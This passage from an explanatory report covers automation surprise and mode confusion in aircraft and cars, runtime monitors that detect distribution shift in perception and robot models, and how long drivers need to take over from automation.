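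Those 18 seconds would probably come in one or two long stretches, because a driver who misses a mode change stays wrong until something corrects the belief. A basic hidden Markov model doesn't capture this, because the belief depends only on the current mode, as if the driver formed it afresh at every step. The framework partly addresses this by splitting modes according to how the driver reached them. In the Tesla Model S it describes, pulling a lever once started adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice also started automatic steering. If the car registered only one of two pulls, it started only adaptive cruise control, as it would after a deliberate single pull. The framework counts this as a separate mode because the driver may believe that the car is steering.

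### Interflug, 1991: the crew against the autopilot

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was making an automatic approach to Moscow with 109 people on board. At 1,550 feet, controllers told the crew to abandon the landing and go around. According to the online database Aviation Safety Network, the captain pushed the nose down with the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tailplane, while the autopilot moved the whole tailplane in the opposite direction. The encyclopedia entry *1991 Interflug A310 incident* reports that the aircraft stalled and the crew lost control for a time. Everyone survived, and Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* lists only minor damage. Users contributed the database's details, so they are weaker evidence than the findings of an official investigation.

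If the autopilot applies 8 units of nose-up force and the captain applies 8 units of nose-down force, the aircraft seems to be in balance. When the captain eases off, the autopilot's 8 units remain. The captain's own effort helped to hide what the autopilot was doing, unlike in the earlier case, where an autopilot hid a disturbance from its crew.

The same conflict occurred in a better-documented 1994 accident that killed 264 people. The first officer of a China Airlines A300-600, a closely related type, pushed the control column forward during an approach to Nagoya while the autopilot was commanding a go-around. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes how the tailplane moved from −5.3° to its nose-up limit of about −12.3° and stayed opposed to the elevator for about 30 seconds. The column became heavy, and the first officer tried to relieve the force with the trim switch, which does nothing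 while the autopilot is engaged.

The first officer acted as though pushing the column would override the autopilot, but both commands stayed in effect. Paying closer attention to the column would not have corrected this mistake, because a column can feel heavy for several reasons.

### Air France 447, 2009: a change of control law

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain was out of the cockpit. The French investigators, BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The measurements stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". The crew then made control inputs that "destabilized the flight path" (quoted in AINonline, *BEA Releases Air France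 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

A control law is the set of rules the flight computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, but alternate law removes that protection, so the same pull on the sidestick can cause a stall. From the pilot's point of view, the aircraft had gone through a concept shift, because the same input could now have a different result.

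According to the bureau's final report, the faulty airspeed readings lasted only about a minute. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The other copilot had read out the message about alternate law, but neither copilot said anything to suggest that they had worked out what the new mode meant for how they were flying.

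The stall warning then made things worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose back above 60 knots and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by that warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

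### What the accident files and surveys show

Nagoya was one of the accidents that led the US Federal Aviation Administration to study how crews and cockpit automation work together (FAA (1996)). A working group from government, industry and research updated the study in *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The group coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports. It also used interviews with airlines, manufacturers and a training organisation, and data from 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers in the cockpit.

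The original investigators found that the pilots were out of the control loop in over half of the 26 accidents, and cited mode selection errors in 27%. These percentages don't measure risk, because the group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path and relied on the investigators' reports.

On ordinary flights, observers found that crews often skipped cross-checks and that this rarely affected the flight path. Pilots therefore get little reward for checking, which helps explain why they stop. Bainbridge made the same point about reliable automation. Crews could also become confused about modes even when they followed every procedure for announcing and confirming them. Those who avoided confusion had anticipated what a mode would do and discussed it beforehand, in more detail than the procedures required.

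Experience alone doesn't seem to provide that understanding. Besides the altitude-capture case, Mauro and colleagues asked pilots to explain four puzzling behaviours of automation that was working properly. The share who offered only acceptable explanations ranged from 83% for an aircraft that overshot its approach course, which can also happen in manual flight, to 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits. Neither flight hours nor years of flying predicted how well pilots did. The hard cases depended on calculations that the flight computer does not show.

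Most surprises are harmless. *Automation surprise*, by de Boer and Hurts, first reported a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who averaged about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases, the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one surprise led to damage.

Surprise also occurs when nothing is wrong and nobody has to act. In *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove each of 20 people twice along a 17 km motorway route near Eindhoven. The participants sat in the back of the car behind a dummy steering wheel and watched funny animal videos. A partition hid the human driver, and the researchers asked the participants to imagine that the car was driving itself. On one of the two trips, a wristband vibrated before certain manoeuvres.

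Some participants were puzzled when the car braked hard with nothing in front of it. Others expected it to overtake a slow vehicle, but it didn't. Looking up from the video didn't always help, because people who watched the road formed their own view of what the car should do, which could make a mismatch more noticeable. Participants spent between 0.4% and 66% of a trip looking around. On the trips with the wristband, this share did not correlate with how distracted they said they had felt.

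The study shows that such surprises happen, but it can't show how often. The researchers deliberately didn't define automation surprise for the participants and identified it afterwards from the interviews. The participants could not intervene, so the results reveal little about whether a surprised driver would do the right thing.

### Individual error or sensemaking?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that reliable automation breeds complacency. The longer it works without contradicting the user, the less the user checks, until a failure comes as a surprise. On this account, the surprised user has failed to allocate attention the right way. The remedies are alerts, cross-checks by a colleague, and training against complacency.

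Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field argued in 2016 that people interpret what they see through a frame, a working idea of what is going on. People are surprised when the evidence no longer fits their frame, and they must then find a better one. Whether they succeed depends on the displays, the procedures and the ambiguity of the situation as well as on their own knowledge. Operators therefore need training with contradictory information, and automation that is easier to understand.

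De Boer and Dekker compared these accounts using the Dutch survey and found three results that favoured sensemaking. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, whereas the complacency model predicts that even one contradiction can reduce trust considerably. Among those who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, rather than through an alert or a colleague. Pilots also blamed overtrust or poor awareness of the situation less often than causes that de Boer and Dekker interpreted as a lack of understanding.

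None of these points is as decisive as it looks. Most of the surprises were trivial, so pilots had little reason to lose trust. A survey of remembered surprises can't include mismatches that nobody noticed, which are the kind a complacency theorist would worry about. De Boer and Dekker themselves acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember having solved the problem.

The ranking of causes is the weakest of the three. Pilots named a system malfunction in 63% of the surprises, and de Boer and Dekker count this as misunderstanding because aircraft systems seldom fail, which is plausible, but the survey didn't check it. They report overtrust as 12%, which is its share of the 315 reasons that pilots ticked. Pilots ticked it for 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. If the 19% reported for lack of knowledge is a share of surprises, as the 63% is, overtrust was slightly more common. When asked separately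 about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge higher than overtrust, at 3.1 to 2.9 on a six-point scale.

Sensemaking explains the accidents better than complacency does, although not in every case. China Airlines 006 fits the complacency model well, since the captain relied on the autopilot and did not look at the wheel. At Nagoya, the first officer was pushing hard against the automation, so overtrust poorly describes the final 30 seconds. On Air France 447, even a more attentive pilot would have heard the stall warning stop and start at the wrong times. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes the two approaches as fundamentally divergent, but an accident can begin with one kind of failure and continue with the other.

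Knowing the cause of surprise matters most when money is limited. If surprise comes from poor attention, an airline can buy more monitoring drills. If it comes from gaps in understanding, Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, its target, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, a 2017 model of startle and surprise, adds that pilots should learn to recognise and hold back their automatic reactions.

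Training has limits under either account. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that training had not eliminated errors in programming flight computers, which persisted across age groups and cultures. It recommended better training and procedures for mode awareness in the near term, but in the longer term it wanted manufacturers to build fewer, simpler modes with clearer feedback when a mode changes.

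### Do behavioural tests measure mode awareness?

To find out whether a new design works, researchers need to measure whether users know which mode is active. They usually infer this from behaviour, such as where drivers look or whether they respond to an error by the automation. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this inference is unreliable. A driver who answers a text message at Level 2 may think that the car is responsible for watching the road, or may know that it isn't and reply anyway. A driver who behaves correctly may have done so by luck or because the interface prompted the action.

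The error could be large. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of drivers are confused about the mode, and that 60% of the confused drivers and 20% of the others send texts. Out of 1,000 drivers, 60 confused and 180 unconfused drivers would then send texts. If a test counted texting as mode confusion, three quarters of the drivers it identified would not be confused, and it would miss the 40 confused drivers who didn't text. A clearer mode display would not help the 180, because they already know the mode.

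This criticism also applies to the hidden Markov framework's proposal to estimate wrong beliefs partly from actions that don't fit the current mode. An estimate of b_ik from such data would mix confusion with deliberate rule-breaking.

Plum and Shi make a conceptual argument without new measurements, so the size of the problem in existing studies remains unknown. They recommend combining several measures and separating a driver's general knowledge of the modes from awareness of which one is active. Combining measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. With both eye tracking and texting, researchers could mistake a bored driver for a confused one. Asking drivers which mode they believe is active measures the belief more directly, but the question may make them look at the display before answering.

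## How can a system detect that its conditions have changed?

Displays and alerts can help a driver or crew only if the system itself detects the change. Runtime monitors are built to do this. They differ in what they observe, and each kind misses some shifts that another would catch.

### What a monitor can observe

The simplest monitors compare measurable conditions with the limits in the ODD. A car can check its position against a map of permitted streets and its rain sensor reading against a maximum. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify these monitors because the rules are explicit. The checks also need little computing power. During two hours of real driving, the tool in *SENTIL* (2026) checked 60 safety rules on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer.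 New data arrived every 11.76 ms, and the checks took 9.57 ms on average.

However, an ODD check requires measuring each condition. A camera-only car has to estimate visibility from the same images that fog has degraded. Tesla's visibility detector has this problem. ODD checks also miss unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, such as a rare European traffic sign.

An OOD score instead measures how unlike the training data an input is. Developers can compute it from the raw image or from values inside the network. Two well-known scores use the inside of a classifier. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020:

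E(x) = −T · ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

Here fₖ(x) is the network's raw output for class k, and T is a constant, often 1. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network has three classes and gives the raw outputs 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −5 and −6 for another. The usual confidence score depends only on the differences between the outputs, so it is 99.95% for both images. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −3 for the second, so the second looks less familiar.

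The Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2018, compares the network's internal features with those of the training examples:

D(x) = minₖ √[(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

In this formula, z is the vector of features for the input x, μₖ is the average feature vector of class k in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average along the first feature has a distance of 5, but one 5 units away along the second has a distance of 0.5.

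Dario and colleagues would classify both of these methods as monitors of the model rather than OOD monitors, because odd internal features may result from either an odd input or a poor interpretation of a normal one.

Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty. In an ensemble, developers train several models on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three models give the probability of a vehicle ahead as 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, the same as if all three had said 0.5, but the two cases mean different things. A common way to separate them is to take the entropy H of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

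I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

With M = 3 models, I is about 0.48 bits in the first case and zero in the second. A high value suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, whereas zero in the second case means that all the models are equally uncertain about the image. Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which limits what an ensemble can detect. If fog hides a lorry, all three models may report a clear road, leaving I close to zero. Conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into error-rate guarantees, belongs to the same family of methods.

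The remaining monitors compare outputs with something outside the model, such as the laws of physics. If a lorry's estimated position jumps by 20 m between frames 0.1 s apart, the implied speed is 200 m/s, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. A second sensor can also expose an error, for instance when radar registers a large object where the camera software found none. The prototype in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) detected inconsistencies between different perception models, but its developers tested it only qualitatively and had not yet validated the switch to a fallback.

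Maps also help. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a driving model whose stated manoeuvre was a nudge to the left, but whose planned path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The two were consistent, but checking this required the map. The lane curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

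Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on a program that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. An aircraft could use the runway's position in the image to work out its own position. They trained the program, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the program missed the runway or if the box it drew overlapped the true one by less than 70% of their combined area, which is a strict criterion.

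Each image passed through the monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach cone, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and with a roll of no more than 10° either way.
2. The OOD monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training set.
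3. The model monitor compared the detector's raw outputs with the ranges they had occupied during correct detections in training.

The table gives the results as shares of all test images, except for the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
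| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another, since together they caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected about 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of errors, compared with the 9.7 that the monitors removed. Errors remained on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors. Only the model monitor was much better than chance at detecting errors on these images.

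This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images taken outside the approved conditions whether or not the program gets them right. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

The OOD monitor did better when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the program was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected every one. The model monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. But the OOD monitor, which uses image statistics, missed most errors under a medium "frosted glass" blur. The program was wrong on 38.6% of those images, and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of them.

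### Is the input unusual, or will the system fail?

An input can be unlike the training data without causing a failure. In the heaviest artificial fog, the OOD monitor rejected 94.7% of the landing images, which was correct by its own standard because no training image looked like that. But the program still found the runway correctly in 70.7% of them, so most of the rejected images did not cause a failure.

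The reverse happens on ordinary streets, where a detector may miss a sight as common as a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied such misses by a lidar-only detector in recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. They labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead of the car. Given a random error frame and a random correct one, the error frame had the lower confidence only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that error frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them is likely to get a high score. A missed object may also produce no score at all.

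Whether to detect unusual inputs or perception errors depends on how the result will be used. A developer choosing images for the next round of training needs to find unusual ones. Automatic braking in a car depends on detecting when the car's perception is wrong, and an unusual input is only indirect evidence of that.

### Why no detector works for every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can be guaranteed to learn OOD detection from familiar data alone. In a simplified version, the detector's risk is

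R = (1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate)

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected risk approaches the best achievable risk as the training set grows. It has to do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might occur, without ever seeing an unfamiliar example.

A small example shows why this fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose inputs are numbers, with familiar ones spread evenly between 0 and 1, and α is 0.5. All unfamiliar inputs fall between 0.9 and 1 in one world, and between 0 and 0.1 in another. The best rule in the first world flags everything above 0.9, which wrongly flags 10% of the familiar inputs and has a risk of 0.05. The same rule misses every unfamiliar input in the second world, where its risk is 0.55. Flagging both ends gives a risk of 0.10 in either world, twice the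 lowest achievable risk. The training data are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them can't reveal which rule to use.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves that detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are far too many possible images for this to help much in practice. Fang and colleagues recommend different detectors for different settings and advise against expecting a universal one.

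Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm may use a different number of examples for each distribution. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known size τ separates the two kinds of input. Their general procedure then reduces to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the examples fill in the familiar region. Limits on how abruptly the probability density can change also make detection learnable.

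I don't expect either assumption to hold automatically in practice. Fog thickens continuously, so no gap separates the haze in the training images from the dense fog outside them. Covering the familiar region can also take an enormous number of examples. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, about ten examples can cover it in one dimension, but in ten dimensions it takes on the order of ten billion.

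The impossibility results, however, apply only to detectors that must handle any possible change without having seen examples of it. A developer worried about fog can collect foggy images and train an ordinary classifier to recognise them. The results also cover only detectors that judge one input at a time, whereas a car receives a stream of images and can compare many before deciding.

### False alarms and delay

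A detector that checks a continuous stream can also raise many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong about a single frame. Suppose it processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames. It then raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. If 0.1% of frames are abnormal and the detector catches 95% of them, it raises only about 34 correct alarms an hour, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that developers report false alarms per operating hour, and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) at the rate at which the events occur in use.

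Waiting for several flags in a row before raising an alarm makes alarms more reliable, but the monitor misses more problems. In one test by Yu and colleagues, requiring two consecutive flags raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistent plans detected from 88% to 60%.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, makes better use of the stream because weak evidence adds up. Let p₀ be the distribution of some measurement before the change and p₁ its distribution afterwards. The monitor keeps a running total,

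Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)])

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The approximate delay follows in three steps:

1. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it is positive on average. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D from p₁ to p₀, a measure of how easy the two distributions are to tell apart.
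2. The total therefore takes about h/D frames to reach the threshold after the change.
3. A threshold of h keeps the average time between false alarms to at least eʰ frames. To allow one false alarm every γ frames, engineers can set h = ln γ.

Together:

delay ≈ ln γ / D

If the monitor runs at 10 frames a second and may raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours, γ is 36 million frames and ln γ is about 17.4. With a divergence of 0.5, the delay is about 17.4 / 0.5 ≈ 35 frames, or 3.5 s. At 30 m/s, the car travels about 105 m in that time, and it then needs another 75 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s².

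A normally distributed measurement that shifts by one standard deviation produces a divergence of 0.5. To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, a monitor that judged each frame separately would need a threshold about 5.4 standard deviations above the old average. It would then take about six hours, on average, to detect the shift.

Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so allowing just one false alarm per 100,000 hours adds about nine frames, less than a second. If the signal is weaker, with a divergence of 0.25, the delay doubles to 7 s, during which the car covers about 209 m. Spending money on a sensor that distinguishes the two conditions more clearly may therefore improve safety more than debating thresholds at length.

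The formula's assumptions hardly fit a car's camera. It assumes that frames are independent, but frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames would, and the real delay is probably longer. It also assumes a sudden, lasting change and a known p₁, although nobody knows in advance how dense the fog will be. If the engineers guess p₁ badly, the total may climb slowly or not at all.

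*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies change detection to software that predicts trajectories. Its monitor tracks prediction errors, which can be calculated once the true paths are known, rather than the images. These errors measure failure more directly than an image score would. Detection is still difficult when normal and abnormal errors have similar averages and both vary widely, that is, when the divergence between their distributions is small.

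### Detectors on vehicles and robots

For years, researchers rated out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors mainly on how well they could tell one collection of images from another. Those scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the collections often differ far more clearly than a normal street does from a dangerous one. Recent tests use driving data and robots, and many involve vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

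*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector design that others have since copied. At each step, the detector takes the VLA model's internal values and outputs a score for how likely the task is to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a statistical test for erratic changes between successive planned movements with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Neither check is enough alone. For example, a robot can move smoothly and still achieve nothing, which the statistical test would miss.

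Researchers can use simulation to test how useful an alarm is. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular points, then restarted the arms from those states more than 128,000 times to compare possible responses. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress.

| Monitor | Test | Missed | False alarms |
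|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar monitor, Yatbaz and colleagues | 6,019 frames from recorded drives | 5% of error frames, by choice of threshold | 76% of correct frames |
| Most accurate language-model monitor, Yu and colleagues | 100 driving plans in simulation | 2 of 9 unsafe plans | 18 of 91 safe plans |
| Fastest language-model monitor, Yu and colleagues | The same 100 plans | 2 of 9 unsafe plans | 38 of 91 safe plans |
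| Sentinel, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Robot tasks such as closing a box | None | 13% |
| Progress monitor, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 12% of failed runs | 7% of successful runs |

The rows should not be read as a ranking, because a missed pedestrian in one frame and a failed attempt to close a box are different events. The lidar result is the most worrying. A monitor set to catch 95% of the error frames would raise an alarm on almost four fifths of all frames, which makes it nearly useless as a brake signal. Even if it caught only half of the error frames, it would wrongly flag 24% of the frames without errors. The network that makes the final judgement needs only 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, so speed is not the obstacle.

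Speed is often the main problem for monitors based on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI assistants. Yu and colleagues tested several such monitors on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that writes a sentence about its next manoeuvre and then plans a path. The monitor uses a language model to check whether the path fits the sentence. The fastest took 0.10 s per plan, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 s, and a small model on a local graphics processor took 30.5 s. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 113 m in 3.75 s, which is further than its stopping distance on a dry road. Yu and colleagues didn't time the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5.

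The results also depend on human filtering that would not be available in a moving car. Annotators first removed 50 of the original 150 sentences because the sentences misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. Nine of the plans paired with the remaining 100 sentences were unsafe, and two of those nine matched their sentences, so even a flawless consistency check would have missed them. The most accurate monitor flagged seven of the 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes.

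*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a two-stage design that addresses the speed problem. A small, fast classifier checks every frame, and a slow language model runs only when the classifier flags something. This saves time on ordinary frames, but the language model can't correct the classifier's misses, so if the classifier catches 80% of problems, the pair can catch at most 80%. The design also leaves the car without the language model's assessment for the first few seconds of an emergency. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that time spent on diagnosis in an emergency may allow a collision.

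Failure monitors have shown encouraging but limited results on physical robots. The monitor in *ReAP* (2026) ran while real robots folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and its accuracy on successful runs, was 80%. If both error rates were equal, it would miss one failure in five and raise a false alarm on one successful run in five. The alarms were recorded but did not affect the robots. On other real and simulated tasks, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) found that one score worked best on jerky movements and another on robots stuck in a loop of retries, and that only the combination was reliable across tasks.

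### When is an alarm worth acting on?

False alarms are hard to count outside a simulator. If a robot stops after an alarm and nothing bad happens, the alarm may have been false or the stop may have prevented the failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against counting successful interventions as false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could avoid the problem by running the same situation with and without the intervention.

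They then asked how many false alarms a perfect detector could afford if each alarm stopped the robot and reset the task. In one of their set-ups, the robot failed in 13.7% of runs, or 0.159 failures for every success. Stopping a failure immediately saved time worth about 0.23 resets. A false alarm cost about 1.3 resets, since the robot had to start again and might fail the next time. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore

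0.159 × 0.23 / 1.3 ≈ 2.8%

Across both main set-ups, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. Real monitors achieve less because they miss failures and raise the alarm late. The progress monitor's limit was 1.0%, and it wrongly stopped 7% of successful runs.

These limits depend heavily on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and the researchers assumed that a reset cost ten times as much as a typical successful run. If a missed failure means hitting a pedestrian, a far higher rate of false alarms can be worthwhile, provided that the response to an alarm is not itself dangerous, as sudden braking on a motorway may be.

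The monitors also raised more false alarms than their thresholds were set to allow. The researchers had set the progress monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new runs it raised them in 7%. A monitor modelled on the design in *SAFE*, with the same 5% target, reached 26.5% on previously unseen tasks. Distribution shift can affect the detectors meant to catch it, so their error rates have to be measured under conditions like those in which they will be used.

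Many alarms also came too late. In one set-up, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any saved point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also back away and try again. In two other set-ups, with a deliberately weakened robot, backing away left fewer runs recoverable than carrying on. The same alarm can therefore help or do harm, depending on the response. It can also be useless if the system has no suitable response, as when a Waymo robotaxi detected water on a flooded road and proceeded anyway.

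## How much warning and what information does a person need to take over?

An alarm is useful only if somebody or something can act on it. In a Level 3 car, the driver usually has to act, and may have spent the last half hour reading. In a Level 2 car, the driver should have been watching the road, but may not have been. How much warning a driver needs depends on their reactions, what the alert conveys, and how well they can drive in the first seconds after taking over.

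### From the alarm to stable control

A handover has six steps. The system detects a problem and issues an alert. The person looks up, works out what is happening, and steers or brakes. Finally, they bring the car under stable control, so that it holds its lane and speed as steadily as if they had been driving all along. If each step starts when the previous one ends, the total time is

t_total = t_detect + t_alert + t_attend + t_understand + t_act + t_stabilise

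The driver's time to take over starts only after the first two steps. In the earlier example, a detector limited to one false alarm per 1,000 hours took about 3.5 s to detect a change. If the car would reach the hazard 10 s after the change, the driver has at most about 6.5 s.

In practice the steps overlap, since people reach for the wheel while still looking around. Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover research, notes that they use terms such as "takeover time" and "reaction time" inconsistently. The review itself measures from the request to the start of manual driving. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites a more specific rule, under which a driver has taken over once the steering wheel turns more than 2° or the brake pedal moves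 more than 10% of its travel.

A startled driver can meet that rule by jerking the wheel the wrong way. Hands on the wheel are even weaker evidence that the driver is ready to take over, because they don't show whether the driver has seen the lorry ahead. The following figures come from several studies.

| Milestone | Approximate time after the request | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7–0.9 s | 21–27 m |
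| Hands touch the wheel | 1.5–1.8 s | 45–54 m |
| Average takeover time in several early experiments | 2.1–4.1 s | 63–123 m |
| Hands and feet in place, button pressed to confirm | 7–8 s | 210–240 m |
| First glance at the mirror and instruments | 12–15 s | 360–450 m |
| Stable control | 40 s | 1,200 m |

Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler measured the values in the first two rows in 2014, with time budgets of 5 and 7 s. The last three rows come from earlier research. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) summarises that research. The tasks differed, so the rows don't describe a single driver, but they suggest that drivers are physically back in position long before they have a full picture of the traffic.

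### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, people in a driving simulator read or play a game while the car drives, then receive a takeover request shortly before a hazard. In *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings of 5 and 7 s with ordinary manual driving. Drivers who had only 5 s made decisions and reacted faster, but the quality of their reactions was generally worse, so measuring reaction time alone would have made the more dangerous condition look better. At 30 m/s, the extra two seconds give the driver another 60 m.

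Brian Mok and colleagues later gave drivers 2, 5 or 8 s to take over before a hazard. Few of the drivers with 2 s got past it safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 s did.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies of urgent takeovers and, as Wiehr and colleagues report, found that on average drivers had 6.37 s to take over and reacted in 2.96 s. In Eriksson and Stanton's own simulator experiment, published in 2017, the car prompted 26 drivers to resume control on a motorway when nothing was wrong, and set no deadline. The fastest response took about 2 s and the slowest almost 26 s, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel nearly 780 m.

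Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median driver took 2.1 to 3.5 s longer to take over without time pressure than with it, depending on how occupied the driver was. Drivers adjust their takeover time to the time they think they have, so engineers can't measure it once and design around it. The slower drivers were not necessarily less safe, since someone who finishes a sentence and checks the mirror before taking the wheel may be doing exactly what the designers want.

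The largest collection of results, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies of Level 2 or higher automation. Drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and more slowly when they had been using a tablet or similar device. They also responded faster to sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and faster if they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment. This practice effect suggests that drivers would take longer on the road than in the laboratory. A participant may get several requests in an hour, while the owner of a Level 3 car could go for months without one and then get the first in heavy rain.

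Researchers still disagree about the shortest safe time budget. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025) describes a debate between those who study budgets of 5 or 6 s and those who prefer 7 or 8 s, and uses 7 s in its own experiment.

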